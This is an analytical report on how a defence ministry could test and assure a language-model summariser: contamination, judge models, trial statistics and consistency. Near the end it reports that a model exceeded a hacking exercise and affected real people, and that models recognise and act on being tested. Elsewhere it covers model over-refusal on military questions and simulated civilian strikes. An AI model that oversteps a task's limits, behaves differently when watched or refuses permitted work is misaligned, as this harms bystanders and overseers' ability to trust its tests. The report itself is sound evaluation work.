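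Other evidence points towards stability. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) gave four models dilemmas such as rain falling on both a watercolour and a dog in a waterproof coat. Across 262 matched prompts, rewording produced no statistically reliable shift in how often the models put the living subject first. But this result is an average, which can stay stable while individual answers change. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) found that under natural paraphrasing, overall accuracy was fairly stable but the answers to particular questions fluctuated significantly.

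The difference affects what the headquarters can claim. Suppose the summariser leaves out something important on 4% of nights. If every report were reworded, the rate might stay at 4% but the omissions might fall on different nights. A risk owner would then have usable evidence about the average, but much less about which kinds of night are safe, because the cells in the table may not separate good nights from bad ones.

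Some of the conditions that matter are known. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) reviews studies in which models were sensitive to the order of logical premises and the position of key documents in the input, and another in which newly coined words severely reduced performance. These conditions occur in military use, where overnight reports arrive in no particular order and operations constantly produce new code names.

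A team can test for such effects. It could take 50 nights of reports, add a minefield warning to each night's batch, and run every batch with the warning first, in the middle and last, then repeat the runs with typing errors. Anyone can check whether the summary mentions the minefield. If position made little difference, the team could justify leaving it out of its table of conditions. If the warning disappeared from 1% of summaries when it came first and 12% when it came in the middle, the team would have to include position. This tests the assumption that similar inputs produce similar results, which detector teams can often justify from physics. But the method tests only one condition at a time, and only conditions that someone has thought of.

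### Coverage inside the network

Paragraph 173 recommends evidence that testing was sufficient, such as "structural coverage" of the model. In ordinary software, this means checking which statements or branches the tests have run. Testers can find out almost nothing about a neural network this way, because nearly the same code runs for every input and the behaviour depends on the learned numbers.

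Researchers have therefore proposed substitutes. Neuron coverage is the share of a network's units whose activation passes a set threshold on at least one test input. Surprise adequacy, which Kim, Feldt and Yoo introduced in 2019, measures how far a new input's activation pattern is from the patterns produced by the training data. By this measure, a good test set should include inputs ranging from familiar to strange. Their experiments suggested that classifiers make more mistakes on more surprising inputs, so the measure can help a team choose which images to label next.

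The link between coverage and real faults is weak. Ashmore and colleagues concluded in 2019 that nobody had demonstrated the benefit of reaching a particular level of coverage, so it was impossible to set a threshold. Harel-Canada and colleagues tested neuron coverage in 2020 by generating test inputs designed to raise it. Raising coverage produced test sets that found fewer defects and whose inputs were less natural. A detector team that reported 95% neuron coverage would therefore have given the risk owner very little evidence about the detector's faults.

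These measures are mostly unavailable for a commercial language model. Neuron coverage requires access to the model's internal activations, and surprise adequacy also requires the training data. A ministry that downloads an open-weight model can calculate neuron coverage, but it would have no basis for calling any figure sufficient. Lacking these measures puts the language model at little disadvantage to the detector, because they were poor evidence for the detector too. Paragraph 173 uses "should", so a team can explain the omission and put its effort elsewhere.

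### Test items the model has already seen

A detector team knows which images it trained on, but the training text of a commercial language model may include the test itself. Researchers call this contamination, and when it happens, the score partly measures what the model has memorized.

Contamination has already spoiled prominent tests. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* examines a benchmark that tested models on fixing real bugs in public software. Every frontier model it checked could reproduce the original human fix or exact details of the problem text for some tasks. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but its *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* reports that frontier models' pass rate on that test's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% within eight months. Much of that rise may be real progress, but the scores alone cannot show how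 much came from prior exposure to the tasks.

Removing exact copies of test questions from the training data is not enough, because standard filters miss items that have the same content in different wording. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) trained models on such items in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*. At realistic rates, these items could raise scores on other questions from the same test about as much as exact duplicates did, but the gains did not extend to related tests.

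Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, sort the problem into five types according to the remedy each one needs. The military examples here are hypothetical:

| Type | How it could affect a test of the summariser | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The test reports are on a public website | Keep the reports private |
| Derivative | The test writers adapted a published account of an exercise | Control the sources |
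| Temporal | The reports come from a past battle, and the model knows which warning proved right | Use events after the model's training ended |
| Distributional | The reports are new but follow a very familiar pattern | Change names, numbers and structure, then compare scores |
| Acquired | A version with tools finds the marking sheet during the test | Isolate the test and read the logs |

A private test set addresses only direct contamination, and suppliers' documents seldom show that anyone has addressed the other types. Angulo and colleagues examined 38 system cards, benchmark papers and evaluation reports. They found that 5% fully described controls on direct contamination and none addressed all five types. The two people who coded the documents often disagreed, so the percentages are rough.

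An outside tester can sometimes prove that an item was in the training data by getting the model to recite it, but proving that an item was absent is much harder. *Uncovering the Tells* (Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only the model's outputs. The tester asks the model to predict the next piece of a document twice, once with the document alone and once with related documents placed before it. These usually help with unfamiliar text but tend to disrupt text the model has memorised. On 11 open models with known training data, the method ranked a data set from training above an unseen one about 95% of the time.

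The method then largely failed on the five frontier models that Lau and colleagues tested through commercial interfaces. Two Claude models usually replied in conversation instead of continuing the document, so their results were unusable. Kimi-k2.6 and two DeepSeek models showed no clear difference between old data sets and new ones. The method also becomes less sensitive as models improve, because a strong model correctly predicts much of the text it was not trained on. For now, a ministry that wants to know whether a closed model was trained on a public test has to rely on the supplier's word.

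### Newly written and classified test sets

Contamination does the most harm when a ministry uses published scores to choose a model. It matters less in the headquarters' own trial because a ministry, unlike most testers, has a large stock of documents that no web crawler has reached. Reports written on a classified network are very unlikely to be in a commercial model's training data.

That advantage lasts only while the reports stay private. If the team runs its trial through the supplier's ordinary service, it gives the supplier the test set, so it should run the trial on a network the ministry controls. The marking notes need the same protection. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) warns that even access-controlled tests can reach training data indirectly, for example when developers train one model on another's outputs. A team that needs to repeat its trial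 every few months should therefore hold several sets in reserve and retire each one after use.

Old classified reports may still describe events whose outcome later became public. Newly written reports about fictional units avoid this, but their relevance is again in question. For example, a staff officer inventing situation reports at a desk will probably write them in better English than a patrol commander would. Ogbonna, Jorgensen and colleagues, in *Don't Let AI Do the Policing*, describe a UK workshop in November 2025 where police, officials and researchers tried several language-model tools, including one that summarised case files. Participants warned that synthetic or overly clean data can hide errors that would appear in practice. MOD likewise tells teams to validate synthetic data carefully, because an AI system can respond to features that a person would not notice.

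A better test set combines recent real reports, which can make up most of it, with invented ones for rare cases, such as a night when one unit reports a bridge intact and another reports it destroyed. The team should score the summariser separately on the real and invented reports, using comparable nights. If the summariser left out important facts on 3% of the invented nights and 8% of the real ones, the invented reports would be too easy, and the team should make them harder before using them to fill gaps in the real data.

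Writing and marking such sets is expensive, and Ogbonna and colleagues recommend that police forces share repositories of anonymised or synthetic evaluation data. Allied headquarters could pool exercise reports in the same way. But any supplier that tested its model on the pooled reports could keep a copy, so the allies would still need to hold some reports back.

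## Requirements, and judging open-ended answers

After the team runs the summariser on a well-chosen set of nights, someone has to decide which summaries are acceptable, and that depends on what the headquarters asked for. In conventional software, engineers settle this with a chain of written requirements.

### Tracing a requirement down to the code

Traceability is the ability to follow each system requirement down to the part that implements it and the test that checks it. Suppose the same headquarters has a message system that must alert the watchkeeper to any urgent message within ten seconds. From this system-level requirement, engineers derive a high-level software requirement, which states what the software must do, in this case sound an alarm when a message with the top priority code arrives. Low-level requirements state how, for example by reading the priority field of each new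 message and starting the alarm if the code matches. A programmer writes a few lines of code for each low-level requirement, and a tester sends an urgent message and listens for the alarm. An assessor can follow the chain down to check that every requirement was implemented and tested, or up to find code that serves no requirement.

MOD acknowledges in paragraph 139 of JSP 936 that machine learning often breaks this chain at the low level, in both directions. In the detector, an assessor can't trace a path between "find tanks" and the learned numbers. MOD accepts that this makes it hard to ensure the software meets its requirements. For major and higher-risk systems, it wants a recorded and agreed argument for using AI over the alternatives.

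As a substitute, paragraph 144 requires the team to demonstrate that, where a behaviour comes from learning, the training algorithm and the data requirements together meet the intent of the high-level requirement. For the detector, this mostly means meeting a performance target on labelled data, such as finding 90% of the listed vehicles with at most five false alarms per 100 images. The marks that people made on the verification images serve as the test oracle, the means of deciding whether an output is acceptable. The team can therefore test whether the detector meets its target, even though nobody can identify which numbers inside the network find tanks.

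The substitute is much weaker for the summariser. The headquarters chose neither the training algorithm nor the data, so it can demonstrate very little about them. Its written instructions resemble low-level requirements in that a team could number them and link each one to a test. But an instruction to include every threat warning does not implement anything the way code does, and the model may follow it one night and not the next. Assurance therefore depends almost entirely on the test, which has no ready-made oracle because several different summaries of the same night can be good.

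### Three requirements for the summariser

The headquarters can recover part of an oracle by writing requirements about particular properties of a summary instead of asking for a good one:

| Requirement | Check in a trial | What still needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| No invented facts: the night's reports support every statement | Split the summary into single statements and look for each in the reports | Whether a paraphrase goes further than the report |
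| No omitted threat warning | Officers list the warnings beforehand, then look for each in the summary | What counts as a threat warning |
| Correct source markings: a report number on each statement, and the highest classification among those reports on the page | A program looks up the numbers and classifications | Whether the cited report supports the statement |

A program using simple rules can extract every grid reference and unit name from a summary and flag any that appear in no report, but it cannot detect that "withdrawing north" overstates a report that only described vehicles moving north.

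The classification marking need not involve the model. If each report has a classification field, a few lines of ordinary code can find the highest classification and print it on the page. That requirement is then fully traceable, as paragraph 143 recommends wherever a requirement breaks down directly into low-level ones. Report numbers are harder, because the model has to attach them to its own sentences. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a survey of intelligence tools, describes a system with 96% citation accuracy. At that rate, a summary with 25 sourced statements would contain one wrong citation on average. No system in the survey fully met the standard of verified intelligence, which includes tracing every claim to a source and showing where sources disagree.

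The threat-warning requirement needs a written definition. The well-studied software most similar to the summariser drafts a doctor's notes from a recorded consultation. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) examined this software in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. Two leading models graded how much particular details mattered, and their agreement was barely above chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.18 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A different pair of models, given a written grading guide, reached 0.66. Without a guide, officers would probably also disagree about whether "locals report unfamiliar vehicles" is a threat warning.

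A page that copied every report in full could pass all three checks, so the headquarters also needs a length limit. It still needs officers to judge whether the page gives a commander the right understanding of the situation. That judgment is part of validation, and checking a list of properties can't replace it.

### Reference answers

The easiest oracle to obtain for free text is a reference answer. A headquarters may have years of morning summaries written by its own officers, and standard software can score a new summary by how many words it shares with the officers' version. These scores are poor evidence of accuracy, since "the bridge is intact" and "the bridge is not intact" share nearly every word.

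A language model can compare meanings instead. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) tested this on questions about statutes that came with official answers. The model's marks matched those of human raters 88.3% of the time, and in nearly all the disagreements the model rejected an answer that the humans accepted. For a safety check, wrongly rejecting an answer is better than wrongly accepting one. But a question about a statute usually has one right answer, unlike a request to summarize a night's reports.

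The reference may also be wrong. Fox and colleagues checked 98 clinicians' notes against consultation transcripts and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. The notes averaged 10.7 discrepancies in one collection and 7.1 in the other, and missing facts were the most common kind in the one collection with a breakdown. The standard was strict because it counted omissions, which a concise note may make on purpose. Still, summaries that tired officers wrote before dawn are unlikely to have far fewer discrepancies.

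A headquarters could make better use of its archive by training a detector to flag important-looking source sentences that a new summary leaves out. In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and Seddighzadeh (2026) trained such a detector on which sentences from patient records clinicians had carried into their past summaries. On 25 hospital admissions, physicians confirmed an average of 5.6 meaningful omissions per summary among its flags, compared with 3.3 for a method built on a large language model. A detector trained on a headquarters' archive would learn what mattered in the last theatre, so it might miss important information in the next one.

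### Expert panels

MOD recommends that a subject matter expert check AI output that supports important or risky decisions (paragraph 180). However, one expert's judgment is an unreliable test of quality. *Better Together*, a study of the standards that US intelligence agencies use to grade analytic reports, found "poor" reliability when people graded alone. Groups of at least three reached good to excellent reliability once the researchers excluded one criterion. The study's reports were simple and self-contained, so real ones may need larger groups. If three officers each spend 20 minutes on each of 200 summaries, the trial takes 200 hours of their time.

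People agree even less about where the errors are. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), two annotators marked 176 and 154 errors in the same texts. The overlap between their marks was 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.34 on a more lenient count. Panels are therefore better suited to answering narrow questions, such as whether the summary includes a listed warning, than to marking whatever they think is wrong.

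Experts also miss errors. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients. They caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors, and caught omissions at roughly the same rate. If officers do no better, a trial that relies on them alone will greatly undercount the summariser's failures. To correct for this, the team can plant some errors itself and measure how many the officers find.

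The Pentagon has instead used experts to look for problems. Defense One (2025) reported on an exercise in which more than 200 people tested language models for summarising clinical notes and answering medical questions. They found over 800 potential vulnerabilities and biases. An assurance case needs this kind of negative evidence, but the total can't be used to work out how often the models fail in ordinary use.

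### Language models as judges

Because panels are slow, developers often use a second language model to mark the answers. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 such judges in about 541,000 judgements. On MT-Bench, where the judge picks the better of two chatbot answers, the judges matched the human choice 79% to 85% of the time, but their kappas, which correct for chance agreement, were only 0.38 to 0.51.

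Kappa is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). Chance explains only part of the gap between percentage agreement and kappa, though Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to it. If chance produced agreement a third of the time, as they suggest, 85% agreement would convert to a kappa of about 0.77. The percentages also exclude every pair that the humans called a tie, which probably explains much of the rest of the gap. A claim of "85% agreement" in a supplier's brochure is therefore weaker evidence than it sounds.

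On JudgeBench, whose questions have objectively correct answers, kappa ranged from 0.27 to 0.88. Llama 3.3 came fifth on MT-Bench and second to last on JudgeBench, so a headquarters can't pick a judge from a benchmark ranking. It has to compare the candidates' marks with those its own officers give to the headquarters' own summaries.

Repeating the test does not replace that comparison. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave almost identical verdicts when Norman and colleagues reran it, yet it clearly favoured answers in one of the two positions. Anyone using a judge to compare an old and a new version of the summariser should therefore run each pair in both orders. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that judges' errors tend to coincide, which limits the benefit of adding more judges. Judges can also favour their own output, which *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026)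 lists as a known bias, so the judge and the summariser should come from different model families.

The judges' most serious weakness for this use is that they often miss omissions. Fox and colleagues built 500 pairs of clinical notes that were identical except that one note had a fact missing, added or altered. They measured how often a judge scored the flawed note lower, counting ties as half, so 0.5 is chance. Eight judge designs scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered facts and 0.50 to 0.63 on missing ones. When the judges saw a single note, as they would in service, none of the designs flagged notes with omissions reliably more often than perfect notes. Rewording the prompt and taking votes did not fix this. The researchers' explanation is that an omission leaves no text for the judge to check.

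Detection improved when the judge first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. The more sensitive of two versions caught 36.9% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the clean ones. If the summariser left out something important on 40 nights in 1,000, a judge with those rates would catch about 15 of them and raise about 60 false alarms. Both versions failed when a fact dropped from one part of the note still appeared in another. For example, a summary might leave a minefield out of its list of warnings but mention it in a remark about routes. Most judges ran without extended reasoning, to keep costs realistic, so judges with more resources may do better. A judge from a second model family did somewhat better on single notes but was still much weaker on omissions than on additions.

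In a trial, the headquarters can avoid most of this problem because the officers have already done the hard part by listing the warnings. The judge only has to check whether each one is present. On a new night in service, nobody has made that list, so a judge alone is a weak safeguard against a missing warning.

Military text can also cause a judge model to misclassify answers. In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) used a judge to sort answers to military questions into full answers, refusals and evasions. Used alone, the judge marked many full answers as refusals, typically because the violent content triggered its own safety training. The researchers had to add a first step, which searched for phrases such as "I can't" and sent only the matching answers to the judge. Three judges then agreed with one another at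 least 98.6% of the time, but the researchers had not yet measured their accuracy against human labels. A judge used at a headquarters would process text about weapons and casualties every night, so officers there should check a sample of its verdicts for the same fault.

### The Naval Postgraduate School paper

American buyers have some guidance on all this. Chandrasekaran, Mayer and Frase (2025), in *Test and Evaluation of Large Language Models to Support Informed Government Acquisition*, wrote with colleagues, mostly at Virginia Tech, for a Naval Postgraduate School symposium. The paper surveys existing methods and contains no new test data. Its most useful contribution is to tie testing to what the buyer can see, through three invented purchases:

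| Purchase | Access | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| A model built in-house to extract names and relationships from financial records | Training data and model weights | Throughout development |
| A model from elsewhere in the buyer's own agency, adapted to fill in internal documents | Only the data used to adapt it | Periodic, with retraining every six months |
| Small search drones that take text commands through a built-in model | None | Once, before a large order |

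The summariser is most similar to the drones, although its supplier may change the model after the acceptance test. For each purchase, the paper suggests checks on capabilities, such as understanding and reasoning, and on qualities, such as reliability and security. For example, the document-filling tool should extract the same name from the same file every time. For longer text, the paper says testers should verify that the output is accurate and coherent, but this does not solve the oracle problem because, as the paper acknowledges, judging writing is subjective.

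Chandrasekaran and colleagues acknowledge that public benchmarks are static, rarely match the operational task, and may not predict success in the field. They also note that average scores hide particular weaknesses and that there is no standard way to measure whether a set of tests is adequate. Part of judging adequacy is deciding how many trials a team needs, which the next section discusses.

### ARMOR 2025

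*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark meant to supply the missing military content. It has 519 multiple-choice questions, each with three options, in 12 categories such as proportionality, detainees and accurate reporting. The questions come from the Pentagon's law of war manual, a Marine Corps training text on rules of engagement, and the Joint Ethics Regulation, which covers matters such as financial disclosure. Claude, GPT and Gemini models drafted the questions from extracts, and people checked that the source supported each answer.

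The researchers report testing 21 models, though their table of scores lists 20. These are some of the results:

| Model | Average score | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.4% | 0 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 95.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 94.3% | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 92.6% | 1.3% |
| Qwen 3 Next (80B) | 82.4% | 1.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 81.1% | 0 |

Guessing would score about 33%. Even the strongest models did worse on moral reasoning and the treatment of detainees than on rules of engagement for a specific mission. All the models are now old or small, so newer ones would probably score higher.

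The format makes the questions easier than they look. One sample question is about the limits on an attack that would probably kill 15 civilians. The two wrong options are that the law forbids any attack that causes civilian casualties and that it permits such attacks without restriction. A reader who knew no law could pick the moderate answer. The law of war manual is also public, so the models have very likely trained on it.

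The low refusal rates also reflect the choice of questions, because the researchers screened their items for violence. FitzGerald and colleagues instead had US Army veterans write 221 realistic questions that a model might treat as unsafe. GPT-5 Mini, which refused nothing in ARMOR, refused 94.7% of these, and DeepSeek R1 refused 25.8%. The highest rate among 31 public models was 98.2%. FitzGerald's team works for EdgeRunner AI, which develops military models and so has an interest in showing that general ones refuse too much. Neither benchmark estimates how often the summariser would refuse to summarise a night of casualty reports, but the headquarters can count those refusals in its own trial.

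### Knowing the rules and following them

A low score on ARMOR is more informative than a high one. A model that cannot recognise the rule on proportionality when it is one of three options should not advise anyone on targets. Johns and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations that strong performance shows competence on structured judgements, not readiness for autonomous use. But in their conclusion they propose the benchmark as a gate for procurement that would show whether a model has the inhibitions that lawful conduct requires, which a multiple-choice test of doctrine cannot show.

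The best available evidence on conduct is *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025), which simulated 90 crises. In each one, a single model played six nations for 14 turns and chose up to three actions per nation per turn from a list of 30. Five of those actions were strikes on civilian targets, such as a hospital or a refugee camp. At least one such strike occurred in about two-thirds of the runs with Llama 3.1, a sixth of those with Gemini 2.5 and a third of those with GPT-4o, even though GPT-4o shared the top score on ARMOR.

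The contrast is real but easy to overstate. GPT-4o averaged 1.5 strikes on civilian targets per run, and a run contained up to 252 actions. The models were also playing nations in an invented war, with these strikes among the available actions, which is very different from staff work. Even so, the simulation exposed behaviour that a single question cannot. The expected civilian deaths per strike on a civilian or dual-use target rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones, as the crises escalated. A later section covers the further problems of judging such chains of actions.

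The summariser doesn't select targets, but it can influence the people who do. A headquarters could test its behaviour by adding a sentence to one of the night's reports saying that families are sheltering in a building next to an enemy command post. Officers or a judge would then check whether the summary mentions the families. A model might correctly answer every ARMOR question on protecting civilians and still leave the families out of its summary.

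## What a set of trials shows about behaviour in service

Suppose officers mark the summaries from 300 trials and find that none left out a threat warning. The risk owner still needs to know how often the summariser might leave one out in service, and trials without a failure only put an upper limit on that rate.

### The rule of three

If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one gives no information about the next, the chance that all n trials are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The team wants the highest p that would produce a clean record 5% of the time, so it solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

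By the statistical rule of three, if a system completes n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. For 300 trials, that is 1%. If the true rate were higher, fewer than one in twenty such trial programmes would have no failures.

A failure rate of 1% would mean a failed summary on three or four mornings a year. To support a claim that the rate is below one in a thousand, the team would need 3,000 clean trials. If three officers each spent 20 minutes marking every summary, that would take about 3,000 hours of their combined time. A single failure in 300 trials raises the upper bound on the rate to about 1.6%. If officers notice only one omission in three, 300 clean trials support a bound of about 3%.

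The calculation is valid only if the trials are independent, the system in service is the one the team tested, and the test conditions resemble those of use. These conditions apply to detectors too. For example, 300 video frames of the same parked tank are nowhere near 300 independent trials. A later section on updates and memory covers the second condition. The other two are a particular problem for language models.

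### Thirty nights run ten times each

A team can produce 300 outputs by running 300 different nights of reports once each, or by running 30 nights ten times each. The second option is faster because there are fewer nights to collect, but it provides less information because runs on the same night tend to succeed or fail together. The within-prompt correlation measures how strongly they do so. It is 0 when two runs on the same night are no more alike than runs on different nights, and 1 when all ten runs always give the same result, so nine of them add no information.

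Survey statisticians have a standard correction for this. With m runs per prompt and a correlation of ρ, the effective sample is the total number of runs divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For ten runs and a correlation of 0.5, that is 300/5.5, or about 55. The rule of three then gives a bound of about 5%, five times higher than before. The table shows how the bound changes with the way the team spends its 300 runs, if the correlation stays at 0.5:

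| Design | Effective sample | 95% upper bound after no failures |
|---|---|---|
| 300 nights, one run each | 300 | 1% |
| 100 nights, three runs each | 150 | 2% |
| 60 nights, five runs each | 100 | 3% |
| 30 nights, ten runs each | 55 | 5% |

The corrected figures are approximate because the team is applying a formula for the uncertainty of an average to a count of zero. Using the 5% figure amounts to assuming that the summariser drops a warning in half its runs on bad nights and never on other nights. Ten runs would then expose almost any bad night, so 30 clean nights mean that at most about 10% of nights are bad, and the overall failure rate is at most about 5%. If nightly failure rates instead followed a beta distribution, a common choice for such data, the same correlation would give a bound of about 3.4%, which is also well above 1%.

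The team can't estimate the correlation from a trial with no failures either, because the results don't vary, so it has to take a value from elsewhere. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) reports correlations of 0.50 to 0.71 on questions that require finding facts in several documents, and 0.30 to 0.77 on multi-step tasks with tools. Most models were run 64 times on each question. So 0.5 is a reasonable guess, and the full range would put the bound for the 30-night design between about 4% and 8%. But those models failed often, and a summariser's rare omissions could be more or less correlated.

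The same paper shows that, for a fixed total number of runs, using more prompts gives a more precise average score than repeating each prompt more often. The variance of the average score is σ_b²/n + σ_w²/B, where σ_b² is the variation between prompts, σ_w² the variation between runs of one prompt, n the number of prompts and B the total number of runs. When B is fixed, more repeats mean fewer prompts, which makes the first term larger and leaves the second unchanged. With 400 runs and a typical ratio between the two kinds of variation, 100 prompts run four times each gave a standard error 68% lower than ten prompts run forty times each. An assessor should check which formula a supplier used, because even Mustahsan and colleagues give an earlier one that divides by the total number of runs as if all runs were independent.

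Trials on 300 different nights may not be independent. If the nights all come from one exercise, they share an enemy, a landscape and a few dozen report writers. The 1% bound then applies only to nights like those in that exercise, and the team has in effect tested one theatre.

### Variation between identical runs

Repeats are useful for showing how much the model's answers vary when nothing else changes. A language model normally picks each piece of text partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much randomness it uses. Output can vary even at temperature zero, though buyers often assume that this setting makes it repeatable. Richard and colleagues cite studies in which runs varied substantially under settings that users expected to be deterministic. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), which covers 60,000 runs of six agent systems, reports that single-run benchmark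 scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run, and that variation persisted at temperature zero.

Other results look steadier. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) reports three complete repeats of a benchmark for two models. The standard deviations were 1.2 and 0.7 points, and the models' ranking did not change. But individual answers can change between repeats even when the average is steady, as they can when prompts are reworded.

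A pass rate can also hide important differences between runs. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026), a study of clinical agents, points out that earlier reruns compared scores or text but never the medical orders themselves, for example whether an order went to the wrong place or was never issued. A headquarters should likewise compare which warnings appear in each run's summary, as well as count how many summaries passed.

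Some behaviour is common enough to be serious and still easy to miss in a single run. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with live internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. At that rate, a tester who ran the exercise once would have had a 79% chance of missing the behaviour, and would have needed 13 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

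### Inconsistent advice in simulated crises

The military evidence on variation comes mostly from wargames. In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) asked five models to advise the American president, in their own words, on a confrontation between the United States and China in the Taiwan Strait. They collected 20 answers to the same prompt and scored how far each pair differed in meaning, from 0 for identical texts to about 1 for unrelated ones. Replacing words with synonyms gave a score of 0.08 on average and changing a text's meaning gave 0.37, so they treated a score of 0.25 or more as a substantive difference.

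All five models gave substantively different advice from one run to the next. In one answer, GPT-4 recommended withdrawing a damaged destroyer for repairs and sending no more troops for now. In another, it recommended spending $200 million to speed up the delivery of automated defences and letting crews use non-lethal force. Lowering the temperature to 0.2 reduced the inconsistency in the four OpenAI models without removing it. Even at temperature zero, rewording the prompt without changing its meaning produced different advice.

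These models are long out of date, and the scores measure whether answers differed, not whether any of them was bad. The most useful finding for the summariser is that inconsistency fell when the models had to respond to one specific incident. Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that this left fewer reasonable options. A one-page summary in a fixed format is even more constrained, so it should vary less than strategic advice, but the team would have to measure that.

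Newer models still vary when they choose from a list of options. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave each prompt to eight models five times. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose among five actions, from no escalation to using nuclear weapons. All five runs agreed on only 43% of these prompts, and at least four agreed on 67%. Some of the disagreement may come from the order of the options, which the researchers shuffled on every run so that a preference for one position would not distort the totals.

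Jensen and colleagues also avoided overstating their sample size. Their study produced about 380,000 responses, but its escalation prompts were all variations on 76 scenarios, so they treated the scenario as the unit of analysis and calculated confidence intervals by resampling scenarios. A headquarters should likewise treat each night as the unit of analysis and resample nights.

The same caution applies when a behaviour never appears in the trials. In the 21 simulated nuclear crises of *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), no model chose an action with a negative score on the escalation scale. If each match counts as one trial, the rule of three implies that such a choice could still occur in up to about 14% of matches. The models also differed in consistency. Claude escalated to a similar level in both versions of the game, while Gemini's results ranged from conventional victories to all-out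 nuclear war.

Richard and colleagues note that two planning teams could give the same system the same problem and receive different options without either having made a mistake. They propose measuring this variation before the system is fielded by running one task repeatedly with the same version, settings, tools and starting memory. Later changes count as drift only if they exceed the measured variation. For agents, the variation can grow over a chain of actions, which makes the baseline harder to interpret.

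### The designed-experiment approach

Random sampling of nights estimates an overall failure rate, but it is a slow way to find out what causes the failures. In a designed experiment, testers deliberately change some conditions and hold the rest fixed. O'Brien (2025), in *Advancing the Test Science of LLM-enabled Systems*, applies this tradition to language models in the journal of the International Test and Evaluation Association (ITEA). O'Brien is a former chief evaluator at the US Army Evaluation Center. The paper assumes a system that answers questions from a fixed collection of documents, and sorts the factors that could affect its performance into five groups. The last column here adapts them to the summariser:

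| Group | Examples of factors | Possible test of the summariser |
|---|---|---|
| Users and prompts | Experience, deadlines, typing errors, jargon, false assumptions | Run the same night with and without typing errors |
| Tasks | Difficulty, from recalling a fact to weighing evidence | Mark the list of warnings separately from the choice of the most urgent |
| Documents | Poor scans, complex tables, obsolete or contradictory content | Add a report that a later one replaces |
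| System | The model and the software around it | Hold both fixed, then repeat the trial after an update |
| Answers | Number of sources to combine, whether "I don't know" is correct | Include nights with no threat to report |

Several of the test ideas use matched pairs, which remove the effect of one night being harder than another. Suppose the team tests the summariser on 200 nights, each in a clean and a mistyped version. It fails only the mistyped version on 18 nights and only the clean version on six. McNemar's test, which Mustahsan and colleagues recommend for paired results, uses only these 24 nights: (|18 − 6| − 1)²/(18 + 6) ≈ 5.0. That exceeds 3.84, the usual 5% threshold, so typing errors probably cause omissions. The team would learn much less from testing 200 clean nights and 200 unrelated mistyped ones.

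Other ideas test a model's tendency to agree with its user. Testers ask questions whose correct answer is "no", build a false statement into the question, or ask about something the documents do not cover. They can also reply "Are you sure?" to a correct answer and see whether the model abandons it. Another idea is to ask for the same fact in both directions, because a model that can name a unit's commander may fail to name the unit when given the commander.

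O'Brien's consistency test repeats one prompt and counts both the distinct answers and the acceptable ones. Variation is harmless if every answer is acceptable, as when two summaries use different words but include the same warnings. It is harmful when a model alternates between acceptable and unacceptable answers. Requiring every answer to be acceptable is a better standard than requiring near-identical output, which O'Brien says some stakeholders request.

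According to the paper, a model is acceptable as a judge for scoring simple tasks with one correct answer, but a jury of experts is preferable for summaries. The paper also notes that a judge's score depends on both the system's error rate and the judge's own.

The paper requires pass-or-fail trials to be independent and interchangeable. For independence, it has testers check that earlier prompts are no longer in the model's context, the text the model can use when answering. This check is necessary but insufficient, because ten runs of one night are correlated even in ten fresh sessions. The paper calls for enough samples to give adequate statistical power but gives no worked example, so teams would have to do the correlation calculations themselves.

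### Models that suspect a test

More trials help only if the model behaves in service as it does in trials. Recent models often recognise that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a test in which a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered, in 96% of cases, that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended.

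A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters to an assurance case only if it changes the model's behaviour. Anthropic looked for such an effect in its audit of Mythos 5.2, using tools that read the model's internal activity. In 43% of audit transcripts, a judge model connected awareness of being tested to a concrete choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports these figures and objects that the company did not estimate the effect's size or direction. Without those estimates, a risk owner cannot adjust a test result for the effect.

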